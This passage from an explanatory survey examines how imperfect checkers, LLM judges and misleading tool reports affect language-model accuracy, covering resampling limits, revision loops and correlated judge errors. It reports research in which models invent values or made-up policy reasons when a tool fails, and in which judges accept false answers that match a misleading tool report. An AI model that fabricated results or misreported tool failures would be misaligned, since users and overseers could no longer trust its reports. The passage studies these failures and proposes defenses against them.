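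If the software stops after *N* attempts, the chance of ending with a right answer is 0.53 × (1 − 0.66^*N*). That is 18% for one attempt, 46% for five and 52% for ten. Ten attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one right answer, but the checker often accepts a wrong one instead. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version of this formula that also covers mixtures of models.

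The limit matters to anyone hoping to replace an expensive model with many attempts from a cheap one. In this example, the cheap model can never get past 53%, while the expensive one is right 70% of the time on a single unchecked attempt. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found real cases of this with two sets of short programming exercises. They used each set's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o.

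False rejections do less harm in resampling, since the model can produce another right answer later. With a single attempt they are more costly. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent's first attempts solved 32.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. When a language model filtered those attempts, the share fell to 25.1%, because nothing replaced the good fixes that it rejected. (A user who would rather have no fix than a bad one might still want the filter.)

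### Revising what the checker rejects

The CRITIC loop revises a rejected answer instead of discarding it. Suppose that revision repairs a rejected wrong answer with probability *r* and spoils a rejected right one with probability *d*. One round then changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*r* − *pbd*.

The first term covers the wrong answers that the checker catches and the model repairs, and the second covers the right answers that the checker rejects and the model spoils. If *a* stays at 0.2 and *b* at 0.1, with *r* at 0.4 and *d* at 0.5, a model that starts at 70% gains 9.6 points and loses 3.5, for a net gain of about 6. A model that starts at 95% gains only 1.6 points, because it has few wrong answers to repair, and loses 4.75, for a net loss of about 3.

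This is Yang and colleagues' formula from the discussion of self-correction, with the checker's errors written out. Each round preserves 1 − *bd*, or 95%, of the right answers and fixes (1 − *a*)*r*, or 32%, of the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues also show that if those two rates stay constant over repeated rounds, accuracy approaches the share of wrong answers fixed divided by the sum of that share and the share of right answers spoiled. Here that limit is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.05), or 86.5%, whatever the model's initial accuracy.

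| Starting accuracy | After one round | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.1% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 86.5% |
| 95% | 91.9% | 89.9% | 88.6% | 86.5% |

In experiments with eight models and eight sets of questions, the measured accuracy stayed close to the predicted curve over five rounds. But the models revised their answers without outside information, so the experiments do not establish that the rates stay constant when a tool checks the answers. They may not, because a fixed set of tests always gives the same result for the same program. If the loop stops when a program passes, later rounds can neither repair a wrong program that passed nor break a correct one, so both the gains and the losses should end sooner than in the table.

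CRITIC itself lowered text-davinci-003's score on SVAMP, the simpler set of arithmetic problems. The model solved 84.0% with its first programs and 80.7% after revising them with the interpreter. When Gou and colleagues used the answer key to revise only the wrong programs, the score rose to 91.0%. The model could evidently repair some of its errors, so the loss came from changing programs that were already right. Without the answer key, revision broke correct programs for at least 3.3% of the problems, and for about 10% if it repaired as many wrong programs as revision with the key did. It probably repaired fewer. The interpreter probably did not cause the loss, since revising without it also gave 80.7%.

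### When mistakes are not independent

The formulas assume that every question is equally hard for the model. They also assume that the checker is equally likely to err on any question, regardless of which model wrote the answer or what the checker decided before. Published tests of imperfect checkers contradict all of these assumptions. These tests mostly use code and mathematics because the right answers are known.

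A model may be right 70% of the time because it always solves seven questions in ten and never solves the other three. On the first attempt, 91% of its accepted answers are right, as before. But if the software keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one, the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of the three questions the model can't solve, and accuracy falls back to 70%. Resampling therefore achieves 91% accuracy at most, and only when all questions are equally hard.

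Real questions vary widely in difficulty. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH collection in 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. According to Iyengar, the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Stroebl and colleagues found that in their programming exercises, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. Easy problems were finished early, so later attempts went to hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to have done so by luck. They then gave each correct program 1 point and deducted several points for each wrong one that passed. If all problems were equally hard, each new attempt would have the same expected gain or loss, so it would be best either to continue indefinitely or never to start. With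 real problems, there was usually a best number of attempts. With a 4-point penalty, that number was at most five for each of the four models they examined, even with no deduction for computing time. With a high enough penalty, it was zero.

The false acceptance rate *a*, the share of wrong programs that pass, also depends on which model wrote the program. Iyengar reports that a fixed set of tests accepts a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, and report that it is higher for weaker models.

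Both can be true. Suppose that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the checker accepts wrong programs at the rates above and never rejects a correct one. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them gets through, probably because they are subtler. A developer who switches to a better model should therefore measure the checker's error rates again. If the checker returns a score, resetting its threshold for each model may be enough. In Iyengar's tests of 19 scoring models, the stronger model's wrong answers were no longer accepted more often than the weaker model's after this change.

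Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's errors. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with models judging their own answers, those of related models and those of unrelated ones. Checking helped least when models judged their own answers and most when an unrelated model did. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for two older families, so a separate check probably repeated work the reasoning models had already done. Checking helped more with Sudoku and mathematics than with factual recall, which is consistent with research on self-correction.

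Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as they tend to do. If three judges each had *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1 and erred independently, a majority vote would lower these rates to about 0.10 and 0.03 and raise the weaker model's ceiling from 53% to 70%. On a set of 500 maths problems, however, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine judgements raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

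No fixed rule works everywhere, so Iyengar proposes that the developer first collect several answers to each of a sample of questions, label them, and estimate how the errors of the model and the checker vary from question to question. Software then uses these estimates to choose the model, the number of attempts and the strictness of the check. On new questions, the best version of this method for each setting came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. The sample has to resemble the questions and models in actual use, and somebody has to know the right answers.

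### When the tool returns nothing usable

A checker can also go wrong because its tool fails and the model doesn't detect the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,024 items built around 16 fictional company systems, such as a bank and a warehouse. In each item, a user asks for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only the tool can supply. The model has to call the tool, which never returns a usable value, so the only good response is to report the failure.

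A second model labelled the responses. The researchers call a response dishonest if it presents a value without a warning or invents a reason for declining, such as a policy against discussing balances. The label does not imply an intention to deceive. Their main results cover the 688 items where the tool was supposed to provide the requested information. When told to base its answers on what the tool returned, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly to 14.10% of these items. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported an error.

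| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | Success | 14.0% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| Data that broke off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
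| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |

The highest rates need careful interpretation because repeating the tool's useless text counts as fabrication. "The balance is [REDACTED]" gets the same label as an invented sum of money, even though it would puzzle a user rather than mislead them. Sethi and colleagues do not give separate rates for the two, and repetition is easiest in the two cases at the top of the table.

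The instructions were only part of the problem, since the rate was still 10.17% without the sentence about relying on the tool. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard instructions of nine software frameworks for building agents, and none specified what a model should do when a tool fails.

The proposed remedy is to make the model write a status line before its answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to give it a list of what counts as a failure. This reduced dishonest responses from 97 of the 688 (14.1%) to 6 (0.9%). Telling the model to verify the tool's result, without giving it a way to declare failure, left 4.5% to 6.5% of responses dishonest. Ordinary software can also read the status line and block the answer if the status is FAILED.

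However, every item in the test is a failure, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. The results therefore don't measure the false rejection rate, which is how often the status line leads a model to reject a good value. A developer should measure this rate before adopting the status line. The main experiments also used a single model, although three others showed a similar pattern. A developer could also repair the tool so that it reports an error whenever it has no usable value. Sethi and colleagues leave this for future work, but their zero rates for reported errors suggest it would help a great deal.

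### When the tool's wording misleads

A tool can also do its job correctly but describe the result badly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines a research assistant that searches an archive of 17,807 documents for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive has 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and began its report with "Found 20 document(s)". The assistant had no way to learn that there were 4,752 more.

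Jeffries took 40 real tool results and wrote two versions of each, one that stated a key detail and one that left it out. Each of three models answered a question from each version five times, which gave 1,200 answers. The table covers the 32 cases that Jeffries had not used to refine the grading, and shows how often the answers made a claim that was false or that the evidence could not support.

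| Missing detail | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a long document | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was cut short | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

Jeffries then tested the checkers by having three models judge the same false answer twice in each case, changing only the wording of the tool's report. For the first three kinds of omission, the models accepted the false answer all 90 times with the misleading wording and rejected it all 90 times with the clear wording. A majority vote would not have helped, because all three models were reading the same misleading report.

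In a further test, Jeffries separated two possible causes by giving judges 46 false answers that models had actually written and varying both the question and the evidence.

| Question to the judge | Accepted, with the tool's report only | Accepted, with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The judges rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. Many systems instead have judges check whether an answer matches the tool's report. Approving a matching answer may then be right, even if the answer is false. The summary of the London election involved the same distinction between agreement with the source and truth.

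Jeffries recommends that a tool's report state what the tool searched, whether the list is complete, which values are estimates, and what kind of thing each identifier refers to. But models still gave document numbers as scan numbers, even when a label marked them as document numbers. Almost every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item, so a lookup would succeed but return the wrong page. Jeffries concludes that the software should refuse a document number where it needs a scan number.

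These rates do not estimate how common such faults are, because Jeffries built the cases around faults already found in this system. The models also could not search again, which they can do in normal use. The clear versions sometimes included instructions as well as facts, such as not to tell the user that a term is absent, which may explain some of the improvement. But Jeffries also found similar faults in two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, by using a short prompt to have a coding agent compare what each tool does with what it reports to the model. OpenClaw's maintainers have accepted a fix.
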